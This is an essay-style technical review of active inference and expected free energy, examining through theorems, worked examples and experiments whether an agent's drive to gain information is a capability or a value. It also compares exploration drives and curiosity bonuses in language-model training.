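The most recent derivations return to the original aim of using a single kind of free energy for everything. In an earlier attempt, Koudahl, van de Laar and de Vries modified variational free energy by subtracting a mutual information term wherever the agent reasons about the future. This is very close to building the objective directly from Millidge and colleagues' equation. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, call switching between objectives in this way inelegant and instead move the curiosity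 into the agent's model.

De Vries and colleagues describe an agent that minimises ordinary variational free energy, but whose model contains epistemic priors in addition to its forecasts and preferences. One prior favours plans that leave many future states open, another favours states that produce clear observations, and a third favours observations that would teach the agent about the world's lasting parameters. They prove that with these priors, the free energy equals the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity penalty for changing its beliefs.

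The proof simplifies planning, because a programmer can now use general-purpose inference software instead of writing a special search procedure. But it does not show that planning by inference produces curiosity. In a later paper with the same title, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) say that they constructed the priors so that expected free energy would result.

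The priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs that the agent is still working out. A prior is normally what an agent believes before it starts to reason about the case at hand. Here, the priors depend on how much an observation would teach the agent, and that depends on what it will already believe when it makes the observation. The software therefore has to find beliefs that agree with the priors those beliefs generate, which it did reliably in the tests.

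Nuijten and colleagues also tested what happens without the priors. In a small T-shaped maze, a reward was in the left or the right arm, and a cue in another spot showed which. Over 200 runs, the agent with epistemic priors visited the cue every time and always found the reward. Two agents that planned by inference without these priors never visited the cue, and they found the reward in 48% and 52% of runs, as if by tossing a coin. All three had the same world model and preferences. (The two incurious agents planned without allowing for how the cue would change their later choices, so the result doesn't mean that a desire for reward could never send an agent to a cue.)

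In a harder test, agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares next to them. The agent with epistemic priors and one of the agents without them both succeeded in 89% of runs. Both came across the key and the door just by moving around. Evidently, an agent can use a world model competently, and learn from what it happens to see, without valuing information for its own sake.

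Defenders could rightly reply that every agent needs some prior over its plans, and that a curious one is as legitimate as any other. This fits *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, which describes planning as the result of placing priors over paths so that they minimise expected free energy. But if curiosity is a prior that somebody places, a different prior could be chosen instead.

### Replacing the motive and keeping the machinery

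*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how to do this. It separated four things that Friston and colleagues' 2015 version of active inference had combined: inferring the state of the world, approximating that inference so that it is fast enough, scoring the possible actions, and selecting one.

In Biehl and colleagues' reconstruction of active inference, the agent first forms a complete set of beliefs about what would follow from each sequence of actions. A separate function then turns those beliefs into scores. Expected free energy is one such function. Biehl and colleagues replaced it with others, including empowerment, which rewards control over the future; predictive information, which rewards experience whose past helps to predict its future; and knowledge seeking, which rewards only learning about the environment. The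 inference works the same way with each. They could also keep active inference's distinctive way of choosing actions, in which the agent infers what it will do, though this took an additional mathematical trick.

This result is good evidence that the motive is a modular part of the design. How the agent updates its beliefs does not determine whether it should seek information, control or reward. But the result is mathematical, and comparing how the resulting agents behave is left to later studies. It also applies to agents whose designers wrote the scoring function as a separate component, and a network trained end to end may have no such component to replace.

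A replaceable motive still depends on the world model. Every substitute scores actions using the agent's beliefs about their outcomes, so adding the locked office to the world model can change what the agent does under any of them.

The information term is optional for someone building an agent. The defenders' best result is that the term need not be an arbitrary bonus. It follows when a designer wants forecasts of states and observations to match a preferred pattern, provided that the preferences take the right form. The critics haven't proved that no version of the free energy principle could require the term. Millidge and colleagues leave open which quantity the principle requires, if any, and suggest that a deeper connection might exist in continuous time, where the theory began. Such a connection might explain why living things are curious, but an engineer could still leave the term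 out of an agent. An agent without it may still seek information that helps it reach its preferred outcomes.

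## Information wanted for its use and information wanted for itself

An agent that cares only about reward will still give up some reward to learn something if the knowledge could change what it does next and the change would more than make up for the loss. Decision theorists worked out how to measure the value of such knowledge half a century before anyone wrote down expected free energy. Their measure, the value of information, differs from epistemic value because an observation can carry a lot of information without helping the agent choose a better action. An agent that seeks useful information will therefore behave differently from one that seeks information for itself. The active inference literature sometimes treats the two measures as the same. *Sophisticated Inference*, for example, lists "the value of information in economics" among the other names for epistemic value.

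### What information is worth to a reward maximiser

Ronald Howard gave the standard definition in 1966. Imagine that a clairvoyant offers to settle whatever you are uncertain about before you choose. The value of perfect information is the most reward you should give up for this service. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had already covered the more common case, in which you can only get an observation that is sometimes wrong. In both cases you compare choosing after the observation with choosing before it:

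value of information = Σ P(o) · max E[R(a)|o] − max E[R(a)]

Here R(a) is the reward for action a, each maximum is over the available actions, and the sum is over the possible observations o. The result is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it sees and do what it would have done anyway. Any reward the agent gives up to get the observation is subtracted separately.

(For a decision maker who dislikes risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the rise in expected utility from the highest price worth paying. The two agree for an agent that simply maximises expected reward.)

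Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors, and the agent may open only one. Guessing has an expected value of 0.5. The agent can first read a sign that names a door, but doing so reduces its reward by 0.2.

| Sign | Value of information | Expected reward after paying 0.2 | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| Right 75% of the time | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.131 |
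| Right 70% of the time | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.082 |
| Right 65% of the time | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.046 |
| Always right, about an irrelevant fact | 0 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| Always right, read after choosing a door | 0 | 0.30 | 0.693 |

A reward maximiser reads the sign if the sign is right more than 70% of the time and otherwise guesses, which requires no curiosity. It never gives up reward to read a sign about an irrelevant fact, such as whether the basement light is on, or a sign it can read only after committing to a door. It would learn as much from either of these as from the perfect sign.

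A relevant sign can have no value of information. If the agent is 90% sure that the prize is behind the east door, and a sign that is right 75% of the time reads "west", the agent's confidence in the east door only falls to 75%. The agent therefore opens the east door whatever the sign reads, although the expected information gain is still 0.049 nats.

Wei proves that the value of an observation is at most R√(2I), where I is the information gain in nats and R is the largest reward or penalty at stake. An observation that teaches the agent nothing is therefore worth nothing, and one that teaches it little can't be worth much. For the 75% sign, the bound is 0.51, about twice the true value. But high information gain doesn't guarantee that an observation has any value, so an agent that follows information gain will be drawn to many observations it can't use, along with most of those it can.

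### Planning with and without future observations

The reward maximiser that reads the sign has to use closed-loop planning, in which an action can depend on an observation that the agent hasn't made yet. Its plan is "read the sign, then open the door it names". An open-loop planner compares fixed sequences of actions: "open the east door", "read the sign, then open the east door", and the same two for the west. Reading the sign can't change which door a fixed sequence opens, so the sequences that include reading it are worth 0.3 and the others 0.5. An open-loop reward maximiser therefore never gives up reward to read a sign, however reliable the sign is.

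A graph of the closed-loop planner's expected reward against its belief is a V, with a low point of 0.5 when its belief is 50:50 and a high point of 1 when it is sure of either door. A sign that is 75% accurate moves the agent from the bottom of the V to a belief of 75% in one door or the other, where it expects 0.75. The two readings are equally likely and shift its belief in opposite directions, so its average belief stays the same, but its expected reward rises by 0.25. The graph bends upward like this in any problem where the agent chooses among actions, so a planner that takes into account how its beliefs will change explores when doing so raises its expected reward. Researchers call such a planner Bayes-optimal.

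Bayes-optimal planning takes a lot of computation because the agent has to consider every observation it might make, what it would believe and do after each one, what it might observe next, and so on. The usual version of active inference avoids most of this work by planning open-loop.

*Sophisticated Inference* presents its own version of the two-door problem as one that confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory. A player faces three arms. Either the left or the right arm raises the player's winnings and the other lowers them, but the player doesn't know which and can't switch after trying one. The middle arm pays nothing but shows which of the others pays. Every fixed sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, so a player that compares sequences by payoff has no reason to start in the middle, whereas expected free energy favours the middle arm. This is a fair criticism of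 open-loop reward maximisers, but a closed-loop one starts in the middle without any bonus for information, because it can plan to choose its next arm based on what it learns there.

### Curiosity as a substitute for foresight

Wei asks how much reward an active inference agent loses compared with a Bayes-optimal one. To compare them, he rewrites expected free energy as a decision problem in which the "state" is the agent's belief.

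Its reward for taking action a with belief b is

R(b,a) + I(b,a)

where R is the expected reward (the pragmatic value) and I is the expected information gain. And when it plans, its belief after the action is simply its forecast of how the world will have changed. The observation it will make by then has no effect on the planned belief.

This is an odd combination. The agent gives itself credit for what a look will teach it and then plans the next step as if it had learned nothing. A plan to read the perfect sign twice even gets 0.693 nats each time, because the planned belief is still 50:50 after the first reading. (The agent doesn't actually read the sign twice, since it updates its belief after the first look and makes a new plan.)

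Wei compares this agent with two others. The Bayes-optimal agent has the same reward without the information bonus and plans closed-loop. The "naive" agent also lacks the bonus but plans open-loop. All three update their beliefs correctly as they go and differ only in how they plan.

At each step, the naive agent fails to count the value of the next observation. Wei shows that this omitted value is at most a multiple of √(2I), much like the upper limit on the value of a single observation. The information bonus adds I to the score at exactly the steps where the omission could be large. The active inference agent's curiosity therefore partly makes up for its lack of foresight, and Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy in this sense.

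In the two-door example, the repair is only partial. If each nat of information has a curiosity weight of β, in units where the prize is worth 1, the open-loop agent reads the perfect sign when 0.3 + 0.693β is more than 0.5, so β must exceed 0.289. For the 75% sign, β must exceed about 1.5. At the standard weight of 1, the agent therefore reads the perfect sign but skips the 75% one, although it would be better off reading it. It also gives up expected reward to find out whether the basement light is on. No choice of β makes it read the perfect sign about the prize but ignore an equally perfect sign about the light, because an open-loop planner values the two equally.

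### What Wei's theorem establishes

Wei's main result, his Theorem 5.5, puts a ceiling on how much reward each of the two open-loop agents loses relative to the Bayes-optimal one:

naive agent's loss ≤ ε/(1−γ) + (C+1)γRI/(1−γ)²

active inference agent's loss ≤ ε/(1−γ) + (C+1)γRI/(1−γ)² − (C+1)I/(1−γ)

The discount factor γ sets how much a reward on the next step counts compared with one now, so the agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. R is again the largest reward or penalty, and I is now the average information gain per step when the Bayes-optimal agent acts. C limits how much more often the other agents get into any given situation than the Bayes-optimal agent does. ε measures how poorly the Bayes-optimal agent's actions score by the naive agent's own scoring. The two lines differ only in the last term, which lowers the curious agent's ceiling.

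A smaller upper bound on a loss doesn't prove a smaller loss, and these bounds are very high. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, an information gain of 2 nats per step, and C at its lowest possible value of 1, the bound is 360 for the naive agent and 320 for the curious one, leaving aside the shared ε term. But the total discounted reward in such a problem always lies between −10 and 10, so no agent can do worse than another by more than 20. Wei describes the bounds as conservative.

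The theorem also rests on assumptions that few tasks satisfy. One is that every observation provides at least 2 nats, slightly more than the information needed to answer a question with seven equally likely answers. Wei needs this because the proof relies on √(2I) being no larger than I, which holds only when I is at least 2. The two-door problem contains 0.693 nats in total. A fixed fact would need nearly half a billion possible values to supply 2 nats on each of ten steps, and the theorem concerns agents that continue for infinitely many steps. Wei points out that in many real problems the uncertainty runs out after a few steps, and that the three agents then hardly differ.

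He also assumes that preferences are strong enough that, on average, the agent gains more in expected reward from an observation than it loses by having less left to learn. A designer can usually arrange this by making the rewards larger, but that raises R, which makes the improvement proportionally smaller. With rewards between −10 and 10, the ceilings in the example become 3,600 and 3,560.

A third assumption is that the curious agent does no worse than the naive one on the quantity ε. Wei finds this reasonable, since a curious agent should act more like the Bayes-optimal one. The assumption may well hold in many tasks, but it is close to what the theorem is meant to show. When the only sign available is about the basement light, the naive agent expects a reward of 0.5, while the curious one gives up some of that to read the sign and expects 0.3.

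So the theorem doesn't establish that curiosity brings an open-loop agent more reward. Wei's account of the role curiosity plays is more useful. An agent that can't foresee how it will use an observation needs some other reason to make it. Expected information gain is a workable substitute, though it doesn't distinguish useful information from useless information.

### When the planner already counts the use of information

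In 2020 Friston and his co-authors gave active inference the foresight it had lacked. They borrowed the word "sophistication" from economics, where it means having beliefs about beliefs. Their sophisticated agent asks more than what would happen if it did something. It also asks what it would then believe, and what it would do as a result. The score of an action a with belief b becomes

G(a|b) = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value) + E[G(a′|b′)]

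where b′ is the belief the agent would hold after the next observation, a′ is what it would then do, and the average is over the observations it might make. To keep the number of branches down, the agent can stop following any action or outcome whose probability falls below a threshold such as 1/16.

In the three-armed game, the unsophisticated agent picks the middle arm only because it is informative. The sophisticated agent, which uses closed-loop planning, also works out that it can next choose whichever arm turns out to be rewarding. The last term of the formula therefore already includes the full practical value of the information.

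Sophisticated active inference also keeps the epistemic value. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), which extends the scheme to agents that reason about each other, likewise scores each action by its utility and information gain before adding the expected free energy of later actions. Wei observes that sophisticated active inference therefore no longer approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. Closed-loop planning with only the pragmatic value would produce exactly that policy, and adding the information term makes the agent depart from it. In an open-loop agent, the term compensates for planning that ignores how later observations can guide later actions. A closed-loop agent with enough time to plan already takes this into account, so the term gives it an additional motive to seek information.

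Friston and his co-authors acknowledge that their scheme becomes Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, a known form of reward maximisation, in the limit of very strong preferences. Otherwise, they note, expected free energy requires the agent to seek information beyond what its task needs.

In the two-door problem, opening a door reveals where the prize is, whether or not the agent read a sign first. A sign about the prize delivers some of the 0.693 nats early and leaves less for the door to reveal, so the total is the same either way. If the agent counts all the information it receives, the bonus has no effect on whether it reads that sign, and its break-even is 70% for any β, as for a reward maximiser. The bonus's only effect is that the agent will also give up reward to learn about the basement light whenever β is above 0.289.

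With β equal to 1, the four kinds of agent decide as follows when each sign is the only one on offer.

| Agent | Perfect sign | 75% sign | 65% sign | Perfect sign about the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, reward only | Guesses | Guesses | Guesses | Ignores it |
| Open-loop, with bonus | Reads it | Guesses | Guesses | Reads it |
| Closed-loop, reward only | Reads it | Reads it | Guesses | Ignores it |
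| Closed-loop, with bonus | Reads it | Reads it | Guesses | Reads it |

Moving from open-loop to closed-loop planning makes the agent more competent, and it then no longer needs the bonus to find the prize. This may not settle whether curiosity is a capability or a value, but offering the agent a sign that is of no use to it is a good way to tell whether it wants information for its use or for itself.

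### How much the distraction can cost

The curiosity weight controls how far the extra motive diverts the agent from its task. An agent that values the prize at more than about 3.5 nats won't give up 0.2 of a prize to learn about the light.

A closed-loop agent with the information bonus scores its plan at least as high as the reward maximiser's plan, so the reward it gives up can't exceed β times the extra information it collects, measured in nats. Suppose the hallway has six signs about six irrelevant facts. With β equal to 1, the agent reads them all and gives up 1.2 in reward, which is more than the prize is worth. The limit here is 4.16. Once the agent has learned the six facts, it stops giving up reward to read the signs, unless the facts keep changing.

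Wei points out that the information bonus makes this worse because it can draw an agent towards whatever it knows least about. Expected reward is generally highest when the agent is certain, as in the V-shaped graph, but information gain is highest when the agent is uncertain, because there is more to learn. For tasks such as mapping an area, researchers use an alternative that rewards the agent for how certain it is after each observation. Wei suggests that an agent with that objective may be less easily distracted, since it is rewarded for knowing things rather than for finding them out.

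Calling this a "distraction" assumes that the agent should be judged by reward. Wei allows that "Bayes-optimal" in active inference could also cover the best design of experiments, where information is the only aim. By that standard, an agent that learns about the basement light has wasted nothing. A designer who wrote the preferences to describe everything the agent should achieve will still consider it a distraction. But setting β close to zero isn't always safe, because Li and colleagues' guarantee that an agent's beliefs reach the truth requires β to stay above a threshold.

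### When active inference does maximise reward

The extra motive disappears in the limit that Da Costa and colleagues study, where the preferences grow ever stronger and β shrinks to zero. In this limit, sophisticated active inference maximises expected reward over any finite number of steps if the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers hidden states exactly. When the agent can observe the state directly, the method coincides with backward induction, which works back from the last decision to the first.

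The standard open-loop scheme maximises reward only when the agent plans a single step ahead, even if no states are hidden. Suppose a corridor leads at random to a red room or a blue room, and a different lever in each room releases a prize worth 1. An agent that picks the lever after seeing the room always gets the prize. An open-loop agent fixes its choice in advance and would get the prize only half the time, so it takes a certain 0.6 instead of the corridor. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) also attributes the problem to later actions not depending on later outcomes. The scheme can therefore violate Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.

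Strengthening the preferences has opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. The closed-loop agent stops reading signs about the basement light and otherwise behaves as before. The open-loop agent stops reading signs altogether, including the perfect sign about the prize, because curiosity was its only reason to read them. Its expected reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5. A designer who turns down curiosity to keep an agent on its task needs to know whether the agent plans open-loop or closed-loop.

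Da Costa and colleagues show that even in the limit, when several plans bring the same reward, the agent chooses the one that leaves its future states most uncertain and its observations clearest. They describe this as keeping options open. They also warn that practical versions of sophisticated inference only approximate belief updating, so how close an agent comes to maximum reward depends on how accurate the approximations are.

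### Planners that cannot look far enough

Real closed-loop planners look only a few steps ahead, and beyond that point they are as blind to the uses of information as an open-loop planner. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, provide a direct test. They prove that, in tasks where looking doesn't change what the agent is looking for, minimising closed-loop expected free energy is the same as maximising reward plus a bonus of 1 for each nat. They then run the same search with and without the bonus. (They give no bonus for the final choice, which lowers the break-even in the two-door problem slightly, from 70% to just over 65%.)

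When agents plan far enough ahead, the bonus makes little difference. In a classic problem with a tiger behind one of two doors, agents can listen any number of times before opening one. Agents that planned six steps ahead chose the safe door about 99.5% of the time and earned almost the same reward with or without the bonus.

The bonus matters much more when the agent plans only a few steps ahead. In one task the agent has to find a target among 64 cells using noisy scans, with a reward of 10 for picking the right cell and a penalty of 50 for picking a wrong one. A couple of scans can't narrow down 64 cells enough to make a guess worthwhile, so a planner that looks two steps ahead calculates no gain from scanning. With the bonus, the agent found the target 66.5% of the time, up from 2.5% without it. In another task a rover has to work out which of eight rocks are worth collecting, and the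 bonus raised its average reward from 11.75 to 19.57.

Wei's account of curiosity as a substitute for foresight therefore still applies to closed-loop planners, and it applies more the more of the future they leave out. So as an agent's planning improves, the same curiosity bonus helps less with its task and becomes more purely a preference for information for its own sake.

Cooper and Velasquez present the weight of 1 as an advantage because it comes from the theory and needs no tuning. But they don't rescale each task's rewards, so one nat of information counts as much as one point of reward, and the bonus's influence still depends on how the designer scaled the rewards.

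In a simulated inspection of eight components, the bonus lowered the agent's average score. The agent lost 50 points for missing a fault and only 5 for a false alarm. With the bonus, it diagnosed 87.9% of the components correctly, against 73.0% without it, but it scored −20.60 on average, against −17.85. With or without the bonus, the agent missed very few faults, so nearly all of the extra accuracy came from avoiding false alarms, and the agent lost more points gathering information than it would have lost to those false alarms.

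## What happens in experiments when the information term is removed, reweighted or miscalculated

The tiger and rover tasks test whether an agent can work out a hidden fact using a world model it already has. Many agents also have to learn the world model, and they can't plan their way to a reward they have never come across. For these agents, the information term influences what they get to see. Removing it, giving it the wrong weight or approximating it badly can therefore do far more harm than removing it did in the tiger problem.

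### Agents with and without the information term

An early comparison used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) trained one agent on the full score, one on reward alone, and one on reward with random noise added to its actions. After 100 rounds, the agent with the information term reached more of the possible combinations of position and speed than the other two. The comparison measured this coverage, not reward.

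Tschantz and colleagues also tested their agent without the information term on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop, because the rewards already guided it well. The agent needed about a tenth as much experience as a standard reinforcement learning method, and this improvement can't have come from curiosity because the information term was absent.

Schneider's master's thesis, *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2021), provides a more demanding test. Its agents learn a world model and use it to plan 20 steps ahead. They receive a reward only at the goal and a small penalty for every action. Only some versions of the agent have an information term.

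| Task | Episodes | With the information term | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 50 | Both versions solved it, a little sooner | Both versions solved it |
| Steering a ball along a ridge | 5,000 | Three of four reached the target, all within 400 episodes | Neither of two reached it |
| Pushing a ball up a tilted table | 10,000 | All four solved it | Neither of two solved it |
| The same table with holes in it | 35,000 | Two of four reached the target | Neither of two reached it |

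An agent without the information term considers only the penalty for acting, so its best plan is often to keep still. An agent with the term has a reason to keep the ball balanced, because once it drops there is little new to see until the next episode. Planning further ahead wouldn't have helped the agents without the term, since their world models predicted no reward. Schneider ran almost every agent only once, so the differences among the versions with the term mean little, but the gap between agents with and without it appeared in all three hard tasks.

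Newer systems combine the information term with many other parts, which makes its contribution harder to isolate. *AXIOM* (2025) presents an active inference agent that masters simple video games within 10,000 steps and beats popular deep learning methods over that span. The agent can seek information, but it also starts with built-in assumptions about objects and how they move, so its lead is weak evidence about the information term's effect.

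*Mind Dreamer* includes a direct ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. The system builds on DreamerV3, which practises inside its learned world model and starts each imagined run from a situation it has already encountered. Mind Dreamer adds a generator that invents starting points, favouring those expected to lead to reward and those where the world model has most to learn. On 20 simulated control tasks, the average score rose from 780.3 to 831.1, and the agent needed 40% fewer steps to reach 90% of its peak.

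Removing either half of the generator's score made the agent clearly worse. It kept practising in familiar situations without the information half, and when the reward half was removed it still explored but was poor at turning what it found into reward. Removing the constraint that keeps invented situations plausible hurt performance so severely that the agent no longer beat DreamerV3. The generator works only in imagination, so the information term here affects where the agent practises rather than where it explores, and an agent can evidently benefit from curiosity without acting on it.

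### Too little curiosity and too much

One of the curious agents on the ridge never found the target. Schneider suspects a poor balance between information and reward, which made it stop exploring almost at once. Li and colleagues study this balance in most detail. Their agent picks the experiment x with the highest value of

β · I(x) − E[h(y)]

where I(x) is the expected information gain and h(y) is a penalty, never negative, for the result y. By "sufficient curiosity" they mean that β meets the lower limit in their theorem, the smallest available ratio of expected penalty to information gain.

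The proof that beliefs converge on the truth has three steps:

1. If the condition holds, at least one experiment scores zero or more, so the one the agent picks does too. Its expected penalty is then at most β times its information gain.
2. The agent can't gain more information in total than its initial uncertainty H, so its expected penalties over the whole run add up to at most βH.
3. Suppose the wrong hypotheses predict a penalty that is higher than the true one, on average by at least A. Belief in them then adds to the expected penalty, and since the total penalty is limited, so is the total belief in wrong hypotheses.

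To bring the expected probability of the wrong hypotheses down to ε, it is enough to run βH/(Aε) experiments. With six equally likely hypotheses, β = 2, A = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, that comes to about 143. (Strictly, the proof bounds the average over the run, so it guarantees that the agent reaches the target at some point by then.)

The third step requires that the hypotheses predict different penalties and that the truth be better news than the alternatives. If every result is equally acceptable, h and A are both zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing, however informative the experiments are. So it doesn't cover the purely curious agent, though that might seem the easiest case.

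A second theorem limits the agent's regret, which is how far its results fall short of the best possible, added up over T trials. It assumes that the unknown function is smooth in a particular statistical sense (a Gaussian process), that small changes in a result cause only small changes in regret, and that β again meets the condition. The bound has three parts:

- β times the most information that T trials could provide;
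- a term that grows with the square root of T times that information;
- the total mismatch between the agent's penalty h and the true regret.

For most smooth functions, the available information grows slowly, so the average regret per trial shrinks towards zero if β stays within limits and the mismatch fades. If the mismatch doesn't fade, the bound on total regret grows in proportion to the number of trials, whatever the value of β.

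Li and colleagues tested the theorems on two artificial problems and two more realistic simulations, averaging over five runs in the plots they report.

| Problem | Values of β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify one of six hidden states, with one informative action out of four | 0.05, 0.8, 2 | Reliable learning required enough curiosity |
| Find the highest point of a wavy curve | 0.3, 1, 3, 6 | Once β was sufficient, smaller values gave less regret |
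| Study a chemical plume without saturating the sensors | Several | Weaker signals needed a larger β, but too large a β made the estimates worse |
| Place energy sources in a small power grid | 0.1, 1, 10 | Regret levelled off only with enough curiosity, and extra curiosity raised it in the meantime |

The plume result is the most surprising of these, because too much curiosity hurt the agent's learning as well as its other results. In the power grid, Li and colleagues also tested an agent with fixed, mistaken preferences, which weighted supply to priority areas at 10 when the true weight was 2. Curiosity about the grid couldn't make up for this error, and the agent's regret kept growing at a roughly constant rate. Other agents learned the preferences by asking a simulated decision-maker to compare pairs of outcomes, and their regret stabilised only when their estimates of the preferences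 did.

The two theorems lead to conflicting practical advice. For learning, Li and colleagues suggest raising β when experiments offer little information. For optimising, they suggest starting with a high β and lowering it as the agent grows confident, which is often when little information is left. After the plume tests, they settle on a rule of thumb that works only if someone can measure the errors: start with a moderate β, raise it only if the information term stays small, and stop once the errors no longer fall.

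### When the calculation goes wrong

Even a well-chosen weight on information gain doesn't help if the agent miscalculates the gain itself. Agents built from neural networks can rarely calculate it exactly. A common substitute is to train several world models and measure how much they disagree, as *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) does. That paper is about another source of error. A world model can lose task-relevant signals when it imagines future states without observations to correct it.

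Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) report a worse failure in *Deconstructing deep active inference*. They built a deep active inference agent one component at a time and tested it with five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of choosing actions. In the test task, dSprites, the agent moves a shape around an image. Only the agents that maximised reward solved it.

To find out why, they compared two agents that differed only in the epistemic term. The reward maximiser kept moving the shape left and right. The other agent's network for predicting the next state was confident only about the action "down", which suggests that the agent had chosen "down" repeatedly and collected too little data on the other actions.

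The cause was the epistemic term, which compared the agent's prediction of the next state with its belief after seeing the next image and improved the agent's score when the two were close. The distance between them measures how much the agent learned from the image, so a curious agent should prefer actions that make it large. This agent instead made it small by repeating one action until it could predict the result almost perfectly. It settled on "down" because that action brought an average reward of zero, while the others brought negative rewards.

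This sign change also separates expected free energy from the free energy of the future, and here it produced an agent that avoided learning. Champion, Grześ and colleagues conclude that the right form of the epistemic term for deep networks is still an open question.

Schneider found an error with the opposite effect. In a small example, an agent that used the usual approximation of expected free energy explored, but an agent that calculated it exactly did not. Schneider argues that the information term appears only because the approximation swaps in the agent's own belief. Making such an agent's calculations more accurate could therefore accidentally remove its curiosity.

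### Six drives in the same environments

Information gain is one of several drives that can make an agent explore. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them in simulated mazes of about 100 states. The agents learned and planned in the same way and differed only in what they found rewarding. Some mazes had a "sink" room that was easy to fall into, a "source" room with exits to everywhere, or a room where actions had partly random results.

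| Drive | What earns a reward | Behaviour once the agent knows the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Reaching rarely visited states | Visits all states about equally |
| Surprise | Seeing a change it thought unlikely | Spends much of its time in the random room |
| Information gain | Revising its world model | Acts at random, with nothing left to learn |
| Empowerment | Reaching states that offer many predictable options | Spends most of its time in the source room |
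| Maximum occupancy | Unlikely changes and variety in its own actions | Much like surprise, slightly more random |
| Successor-predecessor exploration | Reaching rare or isolated states | Much like novelty |

The best drive depended on the maze and the purpose of exploring. Across 135 more types of maze, information gain was best on average for discovering states and building an accurate world model, and novelty for visiting every state evenly. The ranking could reverse in individual mazes. When a maze had a sink room, agents seeking information kept falling in because they tried every action, while novelty seekers avoided the room because they had already seen it. Novelty was among the best drives for discovery when the states formed a straight line, but among the worst when they branched like a tree, because novelty seekers overlooked whole branches.

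Empowerment did badly everywhere. Actions the agent has never tried seem unpredictable to it, so unexplored places appear to offer little control, and the agent stays where it is. Gruaz and colleagues point out that this is an unfair test of empowerment as a drive for control, since most earlier work gave the agent an accurate world model from the start.

The mazes also contained a hidden external reward. Information gain was best on average when the reward was present from the start, and also when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned its location. When the reward appeared unannounced, novelty was best, because only an agent that keeps checking everywhere will find it. A mixture of three parts information gain to one part novelty came close to the best result in all three cases.

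The announced reward shows an advantage of collecting information without regard to a current goal. Kandemir and Çelikok prove a similar result for the case where an adversary can choose each new goal after seeing the agent's data. An agent that explores only where its uncertainty affects the current goal can then lose reward at an almost constant rate. An agent that explores by the square root of information gain avoids this because how it values information doesn't depend on the goal. When the goal is fixed, they find no advantage in information gain. How much curiosity helps may therefore depend on how likely an agent's goals are to change.

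### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Training a language model to reason by reinforcement learning resembles the ball on the tilted table. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that typically only the final answer earns a reward, so the model has to find a long chain of correct steps by chance before it can learn much. The survey lists bonuses for novelty or curiosity as one of five ways to help.

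The older exploration bonuses are hard to apply to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) explains that counting how often a model has produced an output doesn't suit such a large space of possible texts, and that the usual curiosity methods need extra networks, which are awkward to run at scale.

*CDE* (2025) uses a signal that takes less computation. It gives a bonus for surprise, measured as the average of −log p over the pieces of text in the model's answer, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece. The bonus is capped at a fixed fraction of the size of the task reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and the fraction is a quarter, the bonus can't exceed 0.25. An answer with a reward of zero gets no bonus.

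*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a capped term for entropy, which here measures how undecided the model is about what to write next. The term is meant to encourage longer and deeper chains of reasoning. The paper reports substantial improvements even when the model gets many attempts at each problem, so the gains go beyond making its first answer more reliable.

Neither signal is epistemic value, because a model can assign low probability to its own wording, or similar probabilities to two phrasings, without being about to learn anything about the world. These bonuses are closer to the surprise drive in the mazes. They also apply only during training. A model can come out of training better at reasoning with or without a lasting preference for unusual answers, and a test that counts correct answers wouldn't distinguish the two outcomes.

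### Why performance does not identify a value

The same difficulty affects the other experiments. When an agent does worse without its information term, the term must have been helping with the task. But the agent could have been seeking information only as a means, or for its own sake in a setting where information happened to be useful.

Schneider's agents explored with the information term switched on, but the learning curves show the reward they earned with it switched off. The agents could still use what they had learned about moving the ball without the drive that had led them to learn it. The scores therefore measure a capability that curiosity helped to produce, and would be the same whether or not the agents kept exploring outside the tests.

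A poor score is also hard to interpret. In Cooper and Velasquez's experiment, the agent that inspected components lost points because it gathered more information than its task needed. The dSprites agent lost points because a faulty term made it avoid information. A table of rewards would show both as failures of expected free energy, although the two agents had nearly opposite drives. Champion, Grześ and colleagues discovered what the dSprites agent was doing only by examining its networks.

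While an agent was still learning a maze, the rewards for surprise and for information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, and in plain mazes agents with either drive discovered new states about equally fast. But when Gruaz and colleagues gave the agents a perfect world model, those rewarded for surprise gathered in the random room, while the ones rewarded for information gain wandered with no preference for any action.

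## Whether curiosity is a capability or a value

A capability helps an agent achieve whatever it is aiming at, and a value determines what it aims at. Since an agent's performance on a task can't tell you which of the two its curiosity is, you have to look at situations where a capability and a value would lead to different behaviour. Four questions pick out such situations:

1. Does the agent pay for information it can never use?
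2. Does it give up preferred outcomes for information at a fixed exchange rate?
3. Would it keep the drive if it could edit itself?
4. Can somebody swap the drive for another while the agent's knowledge and skill stay the same?

Each "yes" is a reason to call the drive a value.

### Applying the tests to expected free energy

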